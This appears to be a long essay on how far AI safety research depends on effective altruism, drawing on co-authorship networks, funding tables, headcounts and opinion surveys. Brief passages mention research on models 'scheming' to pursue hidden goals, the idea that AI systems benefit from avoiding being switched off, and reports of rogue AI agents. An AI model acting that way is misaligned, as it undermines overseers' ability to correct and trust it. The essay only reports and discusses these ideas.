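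The best-known claim in the paper is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research. The detailed results give a similar figure for authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people provide most of the links in most co-authorship networks, and the safety-ethics divide adds very little to this concentration.

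A different measure gives stronger evidence of separation. 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps along the network, compared with 21.5% when labels are assigned at random. The gap is modest but clear, though labels drawn from shared papers could account for part of it.

All of this concerns the divide between safety and ethics, which is different from the divide between effective altruists and everyone else. A computer security specialist with no ties to effective altruism could count as a pure safety author, and an effective altruist who researches ethics could count as a pure ethics author.

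### What the papers are about

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) is the study that best supports a broad view of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following the citations of 11 influential papers. After reading them, they kept 383 and sorted them by the kind of risk they address.

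The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training examples that make an image classifier perform badly. Other large groups deal with systems that nobody can see inside and with designs that don't match what the user needs. The smallest group, on undesirable behavior, includes the papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the kind of work that made aircraft and power stations safe. They worry that presenting it as being about extinction puts off people who would otherwise support it.

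The way Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers affected what they found. "Robust" is the standard statistical word for a method that still works when some of the data are bad, so a search for it is bound to bring in papers on noise and outliers. They reduced this effect by dropping papers that gave no clear safety motive, but noise and outliers still ranked first. They also left out most preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and everything on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The community that Ahmed and her colleagues studied does much of its work in preprints and on these forums. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this limitation and call for a study that covers the forums.

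Their search also predates many of the papers in the field. It closed on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. In Roytburg and Miller's yearly counts, nearly half of the safety and ethics papers since 2020 come from 2024 and 2025.

It is also hard to tell from a paper's topic why somebody wrote it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the 11 papers from which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started, covers problems such as systems that exploit flaws in their reward signal or fail in unfamiliar conditions. Its authors include Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, the two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy. People who fear a catastrophe may do much of the work that looks like ordinary engineering, though much of it surely comes from people who have never thought about one.

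The same pair partly filled the gap in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2026). They added 1,397 papers, many of them preprints, from individual researchers and 35 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. They compared the enlarged set of 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences.

With the new papers included, misspecified systems replaced noise and outliers as the most common topic. This category covers poor modeling choices and misleading benchmarks. Many papers also dealt with monitoring, which includes interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The new sources are probably one reason for the change, but the papers are also more recent and the categories more detailed. The most common topic is still one that an engineer with no interest in human extinction would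 recognize.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compared the two sets and found that the word "catastrophic" appears mainly in the safety papers, and "injustice" in the ethics papers. Ethics researchers often consult the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. But researchers in both fields worry about unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The abstracts have also grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools could explain some of this, because they make everybody's prose more similar.

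The growing similarity in what the groups study doesn't contradict the separation that Roytburg and Miller found, because two groups can work on the same problem without ever writing a paper together.

### A core inside a wider field

None of these studies measured who is an effective altruist. Observing a community can show how it recruits and persuades people, but not how large it is compared with the rest of the field. Co-authorship data can show that two groups rarely write papers together, but not what either group believes. A review of papers shows what researchers work on, but it covers only the papers its search found.

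Together, these studies suggest a cohesive core, with its own forums, forecasts and prizes, inside a much wider body of safety work. This is evidence against the claim that only effective altruists work on AI safety, if "safety" is meant broadly. It is weaker evidence if "safety" is meant narrowly, because an engineer who makes a classifier cope with bad labels may have no view on whether AI will kill us.

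The core is more visible than a count of papers would suggest. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She thinks readers may mistake their views for the expert consensus. Pure safety papers make up less than 3% of the papers Roytburg and Miller collected. A list of influential people need not match a count of conference papers, but the contrast helps explain why the public associates the field with its most prominent members.

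*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. It mainly examined why so few of these researchers run studies with human participants, but it also asked everyone to rate the risk (likelihood multiplied by severity) of four possible harms. Respondents rated human extinction and biased decisions as higher risks than the other two. Technical researchers, social scientists and governance specialists gave similar ratings, although governance specialists thought the four harms more imminent.

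The study by Bo and colleagues is one of the few pieces of evidence that concern about extinction extends beyond the technical side of the field, and that people can hold it alongside concern about bias. But the evidence is weak. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together, so their sample probably included few people who despise the other side. They also didn't ask about effective altruism.

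Technical researchers in the survey collaborated across disciplines less than anyone else, and they valued studies with human participants less than social scientists did. One governance researcher complained that even at this conference "the safety groups have money and presence". But a philosopher interviewed thought that the two camps use different methods but think in the same way, and had found it hard to meet the right people.

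### Distance from the universities

The core of the field developed largely outside universities, and its members disagree about whether that was a mistake. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the dispute. It criticizes a circle of funders and researchers that includes Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving.

Universities share the blame for the distance between academia and the AI safety community. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed people who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Because universities did not take them seriously, people worried about existential risk had little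 reason to wait for academic approval, so they built their own institutions.

They also had practical reasons to stay outside. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than any university can afford, and many researchers think they need to be inside a company to study the best systems. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science works poorly, and overworked reviewers are handing papers to ChatGPT. By contrast, a post on LessWrong can get detailed criticism within days.

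That criticism comes mostly from people who already share the author's assumptions. Even researchers who work on alignment for a living have to win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which is close to a definition of insularity. They also said that they didn't know how to write such papers and that they were too busy.

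The habit has harmed the research itself. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact steps a model goes through, keep rediscovering methods that the older field already had. A more serious criticism concerns research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. A group of researchers cited by Transformer compares this work to the ape-language experiments of 50 years ago, in which researchers who wanted to find language read too much into what the animals did. The group points out that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom already expected dangerous AI soon. These critics take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

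The prejudice is mutual. A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that the safety community probably looks down on traditional academia as a source of good work. In the same interviews, a policy manager at a non-profit worried about the opposite error, that everyone assumes the AI companies have the best scientists and must know what they are talking about. But a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar there was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If university scientists leave the subject to the companies and the non-profits, outsiders will have to rely on sources with either a commercial interest or a strong prior belief.

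The distance between AI safety and the wider research community may be shrinking. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. But MATS depends on the same circle of donors, so more applicants alone won't make the field more independent of them.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a remedy that researchers could adopt without joining a university. They would have to publish the materials behind their results, document their methods and disclose what happened when they had people attack their own systems. This would help most with experiments, because a skeptic with the prompts and code could repeat them. It would help much less with forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive, since nobody can rerun those.

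## Who pays for the field and who works in it

The donors behind MATS also pay for much of the rest of the field. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued that a network of donors had manufactured public distrust of the technology. Fortune (2025) reported that he was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of these donors, who traces more than $1 billion spent on existential risk from AI to a small circle in the effective altruism movement. She names Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried.

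The sum is plausible. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that itself depends on such grants, guesses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion by mid-2026. Manifund, an online grant-making platform, has traced about $2.8 billion since 2003, although it had to guess for donors that don't report what they give. To see how far the field depends on effective altruists, we also need to know what everybody else spent.

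### The donors

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main donors gave in 2025, the latest complete year, and projects what they will give in 2026.

| Donor | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
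| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Five smaller donors | 7 | 78 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total, and most of the rest also came from people close to the movement. Longview advises rich donors, many of them effective altruists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away Tallinn's money. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller donor, began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The clearest exception, Schmidt Sciences, gave less than 2%. It is the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

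These figures are rough, and some money appears twice because donors on the list also give through one another. Coefficient's $409 million combines two funds, one of which covers global catastrophes in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $351 million. Using that figure instead lowers Coefficient's share only to 69%. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical safety alone, up from $46 million the year before.

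Funding has since grown very quickly. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Its share for 2026 is still expected to fall to 54%, because the other donors' combined giving is expected to grow even faster. The largest addition among them is an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November, the foundation had not published a list of the grants. If the money arrives, the field will depend less on effective altruists and more on how well an AI company does.

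More donors don't always bring more independent judgment, because they may share an adviser. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient, mentions dozens of other funders that Coefficient advises, some with billions to give. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs the active approval of just one person besides the colleague who investigated it. If these few people all overlook the same problem, much of the field will too.

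Grantees' lists of supporters can therefore look more varied than they are. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of the research group FAR.AI in 2025: Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies), and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Georgetown center has itself received large grants from Coefficient, so the five supporters represent about four separate sources of money.

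Astralis, a British foundation with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates. It refuses money from governments, the major AI companies and those companies' employees.

Alexander Berger, who heads the largest funder, was slow to accept the case for AI work. He joined what is now Coefficient to research global health, and *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes him as a bit skeptical of the focus on AI. Berger writes in his letter that he doubted the work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Every year he half expected AI progress to slow, and it didn't. His change of mind is a little evidence that AI's progress can persuade a doubter, though he had spent a decade among colleagues who were already convinced the work was important.

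### Adding companies and governments

The bulletin's table leaves out most of what governments and companies spend. DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, allotted £66 million (about $88 million) to the country's AI Security Institute for 2025/26. AI companies don't publish their safety budgets, but we can guess at them from the number of safety staff. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the figures behind Olson's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*: about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

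Let c be the yearly cost of one of those 373 people in millions of dollars, including the computing power they use. Suppose also that every 2025 donor in the table except Schmidt Sciences has ties to effective altruism, which makes the movement's share as large as the table allows. Then:

EA-linked share = 556 / (566 + 88 + 373c)

| What the total includes | Total ($ million) | EA-linked share | Coefficient's share |
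|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy only | 566 | 98% | 72% |
| Plus Britain's institute | 654 | 85% | 63% |
| Plus company staff at $0.5 million each | 841 | 66% | 49% |
| Plus company staff at $1 million each | 1,027 | 54% | 40% |
| Plus company staff at $2 million each | 1,400 | 40% | 29% |

The costs per person are assumptions. If a safety employee costs more than about $1.2 million a year, EA-linked donors account for less than half of the total. That cost is plausible, since Berger complains of losing recruits to companies where they could earn millions.

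The movement's share would fall further if the calculation also included other governments, universities and companies beyond those four. In October 2026, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million over five years to British safety and security research. But nobody has defined "safety" for the staff count. Mentat notes that the count adds an xAI team of two or three people to about 200 at OpenAI, whose jobs may be quite different.

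The claim that effective altruists pay for AI safety as a whole is probably wrong, or at best half right. But the money OpenAI spends on its engineers' salaries isn't available to researchers who want to study catastrophic risk outside the companies and the government. For them, the first row is closest to the truth, and nearly all the money comes from one network.

### How many people, and who they are

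According to one 2025 estimate, about 1,100 people work full-time in the field, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. The figure for 2022 was about 400. The person who compiled the 2025 estimate listed 70 technical organizations and 49 others, then guessed each one's safety staff from its website, LinkedIn and publications.

Readers soon found that the list included one organization twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. It also probably undercounted the safety teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One reader noticed that updates kept raising the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be one and a half to two times as high. Olson's 373 can't simply be added to the 1,100, which already includes company teams.

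The method is also more likely to include organizations that the AI safety community recognizes as its own. An engineer who makes medical software more reliable appears in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of papers, but not in this headcount. So the count of 1,100 covers the narrower field, where effective altruism is strongest.

AE Studio, a software company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most were under 30, about 55% called themselves politically progressive, and only four were conservatives. It also reports that 84% were men and that men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Both figures can be right if about 7% of respondents were neither men nor women or didn't give their gender.

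Most of these researchers doubted that their field was on track to solve alignment, and roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that their colleagues did. If insiders overestimated how extreme their own community was, outsiders who had read only its boldest members could easily do the same. These answers predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and the forecasts in particular may have changed.

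Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, so the sample over-represents people who use the community's forums, but that can't easily explain so large a shortage of conservatives. They warn that the shortage could cause trouble as safety work turns towards policy, because half of the politicians the field needs to persuade will find almost nobody in it who votes as they do.

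The effective altruism movement has a similar profile. About 3,500 people answered the 2022 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research group that surveys the movement every couple of years. Roughly two-thirds were men, about three-quarters were white, and about three-quarters placed themselves on the left or center-left, with only a few percent on the right. Global poverty remained the most popular cause in the surveys up to 2020, while AI rose towards the top. AE Studio surveyed effective altruists too, and found that they predicted their own community's priorities less accurately than alignment researchers predicted theirs.

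The resemblance between the two groups proves little, since many software companies and university departments are also full of young, left-leaning men. Asking safety workers whether they are effective altruists would be better, but their answers would be hard to interpret because fewer people now want to be called that.

### Dropping the label

After FTX collapsed, many people who had called themselves effective altruists began calling themselves "EA-adjacent" or stopped mentioning the movement. Institutions have changed their names too. In August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund closed, and its parent organization replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund's outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over certain kinds of grants.

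Some organizations change their names for reasons other than hiding ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy never had "effective altruism" in its name, and Berger says it became Coefficient Giving because it now works with many donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than twice as much as the year before. Some people have also changed their minds about effective altruism but are still concerned about AI.

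Effective altruism's share of the field can vary widely depending on how we measure it. Suppose that, of 100 safety researchers, 30 call themselves effective altruists, 30 came into the field through the movement but have dropped the name, 25 have only taken its money, and 15 have no connection to it. The movement's share is 30% if we count only those who use the name, 60% if we add those who came into the field through it, and 85% if we count everyone with any tie to it.

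The 30% figure is relevant to who will defend the movement in public. The 60% figure matters more for estimating how many independent judgments the 100 researchers represent. The 85% figure is the share who could feel some pressure not to annoy a funder.

A count of self-described effective altruists would miss some personal ties between funders and the groups they fund. MATS began as a student side project, and its first grant from Berger's organization, in 2019, was for $250,000. It now takes several groups of around 100 people each year, and says that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses in his letter that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025. She had worked as a data scientist for a decade, and nothing suggests that the appointment was improper.

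### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022. Horizon finds and trains people who understand technology, and pays their salaries while they work for a host office. Congressional offices have small budgets and few technical experts, so they have good reason to accept the fellows.

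Critics told Politico that Horizon's fellows belonged to a network pulling Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions and that fellows work for their hosts. Open Philanthropy, which funded the fellows, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing them.

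The critics may still have a point even if the replies are accurate. A funder doesn't have to give instructions if the people it helps into office already share its view of the problem. An office with one AI expert will also tend to ask that expert which AI problems matter.

But groups outside effective altruism have long placed fellows in Congress too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through that association. Anyone who objects to Horizon's fellows because of who pays them should object at least as much to these fellows, since the companies would be subject to the rules the offices were considering.

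The reporting shows that the fellows had access, but not what they changed. If they were meant to distract Congress from present harm, they had little success. The most prominent AI measure that Congress passed in the next two years, the Take It Down Act of 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Measuring the fellows' influence properly would require comparing bills from offices that had a fellow with bills from similar offices that did not.

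Coefficient is still building its presence in the capital. In 2026 it hired Caleb Watney to lead its work on AI policy there.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's early history is harder to separate from effective altruism. Dario Amodei was an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who joined the company in 2025.

Anthropic also raised early money from this circle. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that Tallinn led the company's first large investment round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic, and listed among the donors above) also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, who is not an effective altruist. Bankman-Fried made a much larger investment in 2022. Anthropic later set up a trust with the power to choose some of the company's directors, and one of the first trustees,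 Zach Robinson, soon became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Anthropic's leaders distance themselves from the effective altruist label. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and did not identify with the term, which she thought was a bit outdated. She knows best what she calls herself, but her answer leaves out a great deal about the company's origins, and people within the movement complained about it.

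The early ties don't show that effective altruists control Anthropic today. Amazon and Google have since invested far more than its first backers did, and the company listed on the stock market in the autumn of 2026. Most of its employees joined long after the first funding rounds. Some of its harshest critics are effective altruists who think it has given up safety for sales.

Money is now likely to flow the other way, from Anthropic to the field. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and employees have promised shares worth billions, which the company has said it will match. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that $40 billion a year in new giving depends on two stock-market listings. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but 80,000 Hours thinks the field could receive nearly $5 billion a year, about as much as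 philanthropists have given it in its whole history.

If the field received $5 billion a year on top of the 2026 total, and Coefficient kept giving $1 billion, Coefficient's share would fall to about 15%. The field would then depend much less on one funder, but heavily on the share prices of the companies it studies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz already have much of their wealth tied up in AI. He asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher.

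Williams (2026) raises a concern other than a crash. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI companies, and too willing to let machines inherit the future, to lead the opposition to the industry. Williams wants humanists to lead it instead. Sacks has nearly the opposite complaint, that effective altruists turn the public against the industry.

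For example, Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates companies' safety practices, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* acknowledges that three downgrades suggest SaferAI's ratings are not simply friendly. But it objects that no regulator makes such groups disclose their conflicts of interest, whereas a drug company's evaluators would have to.

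Coefficient has tried to address its own conflict of interest. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, neither it nor Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation will keep a stake in the for-profit AI companies it invests in. The shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient doesn't profit when it funds policy work that affects those companies. The arrangement doesn't cover donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic, and they may soon fund much of the field.

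## Surveys of AI researchers and of the public

Surveys can measure, within limits, what people outside the field think about AI, which grant records and staff lists don't show. The most useful surveys for testing whether concern extends beyond effective altruism sample machine-learning researchers who published at large technical conferences, because getting a paper accepted there doesn't depend on belonging to the movement.

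### Machine-learning researchers

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority.

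A similar survey in 2016 had put that figure at 47%, but Zhang and colleagues used a different definition of safety. Theirs covered making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends, which few engineers would oppose. The 68% therefore shows wide support for safety in the broad sense but is only weak evidence of concern about extinction. When the surveyed researchers rated a list of problems, they put bias in criminal justice, self-driving cars and failures of critical systems near the top. They gave significantly less weight than the American public did to keeping AI aligned with human values.

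*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They contacted about 18,500 working addresses and got 2,778 replies, or 15%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

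That range is wide because the answers depended heavily on wording. One group gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. Another group gave the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause the disaster, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first:

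P(disaster through loss of control) ≤ P(disaster from AI)

Naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. The forecasts of progress were similarly inconsistent. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they put the 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable at 2116. Researchers whose answers about two nearly identical milestones differ by 69 years don't have a settled probability of extinction for a survey to measure, so a median of 5% means roughly "unlikely, but not negligible".

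The other weakness is the 85% who didn't reply. The invitation gave little away about the questions, which should have made it less attractive to worried researchers in particular, but nobody can be sure. The worst case is easy to work out, though. If u is the share of non-respondents who would have given a 10% chance or more, then the share among everybody contacted is:

0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × u

If u is zero, the result is about 6%, or about a thousand published researchers. By the estimate described earlier, the whole AI safety field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, or perhaps 800 if that estimate was half the true number. Even if all 800 were among the thousand, about 200 of the researchers who gave such answers would not have worked full-time in AI safety. The number is probably much higher, because many people in the field work on policy and don't publish at these conferences.

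Grace runs AI Impacts, a research group that has received money from Open Philanthropy, and several of Zhang's co-authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The researchers asking the survey questions therefore came largely from effective altruist circles, though the respondents did not. It would be worth having a pollster critical of effective altruism repeat the survey with different wording.

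In Grace's survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. When the Pew Research Center polled about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024, 56% expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

A smaller survey better separates concern about AI from familiarity with the movement's ideas. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help systems with very different goals achieve them. So at least 57% (78 minus 21) agreed without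 having heard of an idea that is common on the safety community's forums. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. A supporter could say they are unconcerned because they don't know the ideas, while a skeptic could say that people who find a worry silly don't read about it.

Outside researchers disagree with the safety community over what to do. About two-thirds of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or slowing AI development. In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, roughly 70% of the 475 respondents opposed halting research on AGI until it could be made fully safe. All these surveys predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, so researchers may have changed their minds since, in either direction.

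### The American public in September 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in September 2026, after AI executives called for a slowdown and news outlets ran many reports of rogue AI agents.

Public First, a London firm, interviewed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

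At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The phrase "could potentially" includes very unlikely outcomes, and a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can still be somewhat concerned. The 73% therefore doesn't conflict with the lower figure from Politico, but it is weaker evidence of how likely people think the disaster is.

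The same poll found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% opposed this. The result is more impressive because the question mentions a drawback, but it isn't one that most people would feel. A question about paying more for software, or about letting China catch up, would be a harder test of support.

Earlier in the month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Of these, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely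 or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

The public's concerns don't closely match those of people who work on AI safety. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Loss of control, which writers from Wiener to Bostrom have warned about, was therefore the less common choice. But the field's funders have worried about misuse from the start, and someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus has a good reason to support safety rules.

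Many people's worries about AI start with their own lives. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks that could run the interstate around the clock. He also mentioned *The Terminator*. That 1984 film has probably done more than any philosopher to make people think of machines turning on their makers, so it is hard to credit the whole idea to effective altruism.

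Politico's pollster also asked about the critics' charge that AI executives talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The critics' explanation was a minority view, even though 74% of people have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll.

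### Republicans and Democrats

Democrats are more concerned about AI than Republicans, but the gap varies with the question. In August 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on this question.

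| Question | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI strictly (Rutgers) | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, in Anadolu Agency) | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Pause development (Politico, in Anadolu Agency) | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

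Politico's pollster grouped people by their 2024 vote and the others grouped them by party, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the pattern is suggestive. The partisan gap is widest on the speed of development, where President Trump has clearly resisted a slowdown. It nearly disappears on regulation, where a Republican can be strict without contradicting him so directly. Still, more than half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, after Trump had spent weeks saying otherwise.

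The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March, and 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents all held this view.

Neither party has gained much from this, and either could still win over many voters. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and they favored the Democrats by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error. Far fewer people chose a party when AP-NORC let them reject both. In that poll, 39% rejected both, 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. In July, 51% told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

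### How much depends on the question

Support for stopping AI development ranges from under a third to almost two-thirds of respondents, depending on who runs the survey and what other answers it offers. The highest figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) and deserves some suspicion because the institute campaigns for a pause.

| Poll | What people could choose | Share for stopping or pausing |
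|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce the risks; or continue, for the benefits | 48% (31% would continue) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety; slow down; or one of two other answers | 30% (47% would slow down) |

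The results probably differ more because the polls offered different answers than because opinion changed over the year. A pause sounds prudent when the question mentions no drawback, but fewer people support it when the alternative comes with benefits, and fewer still when they can choose a milder remedy. The institute's poll doesn't look badly biased compared with the others, since the independent poll found 77% support for either stopping or slowing down. Still, a campaigner could quote two-thirds support for a pause and a lobbyist 30%, both from honest polls.

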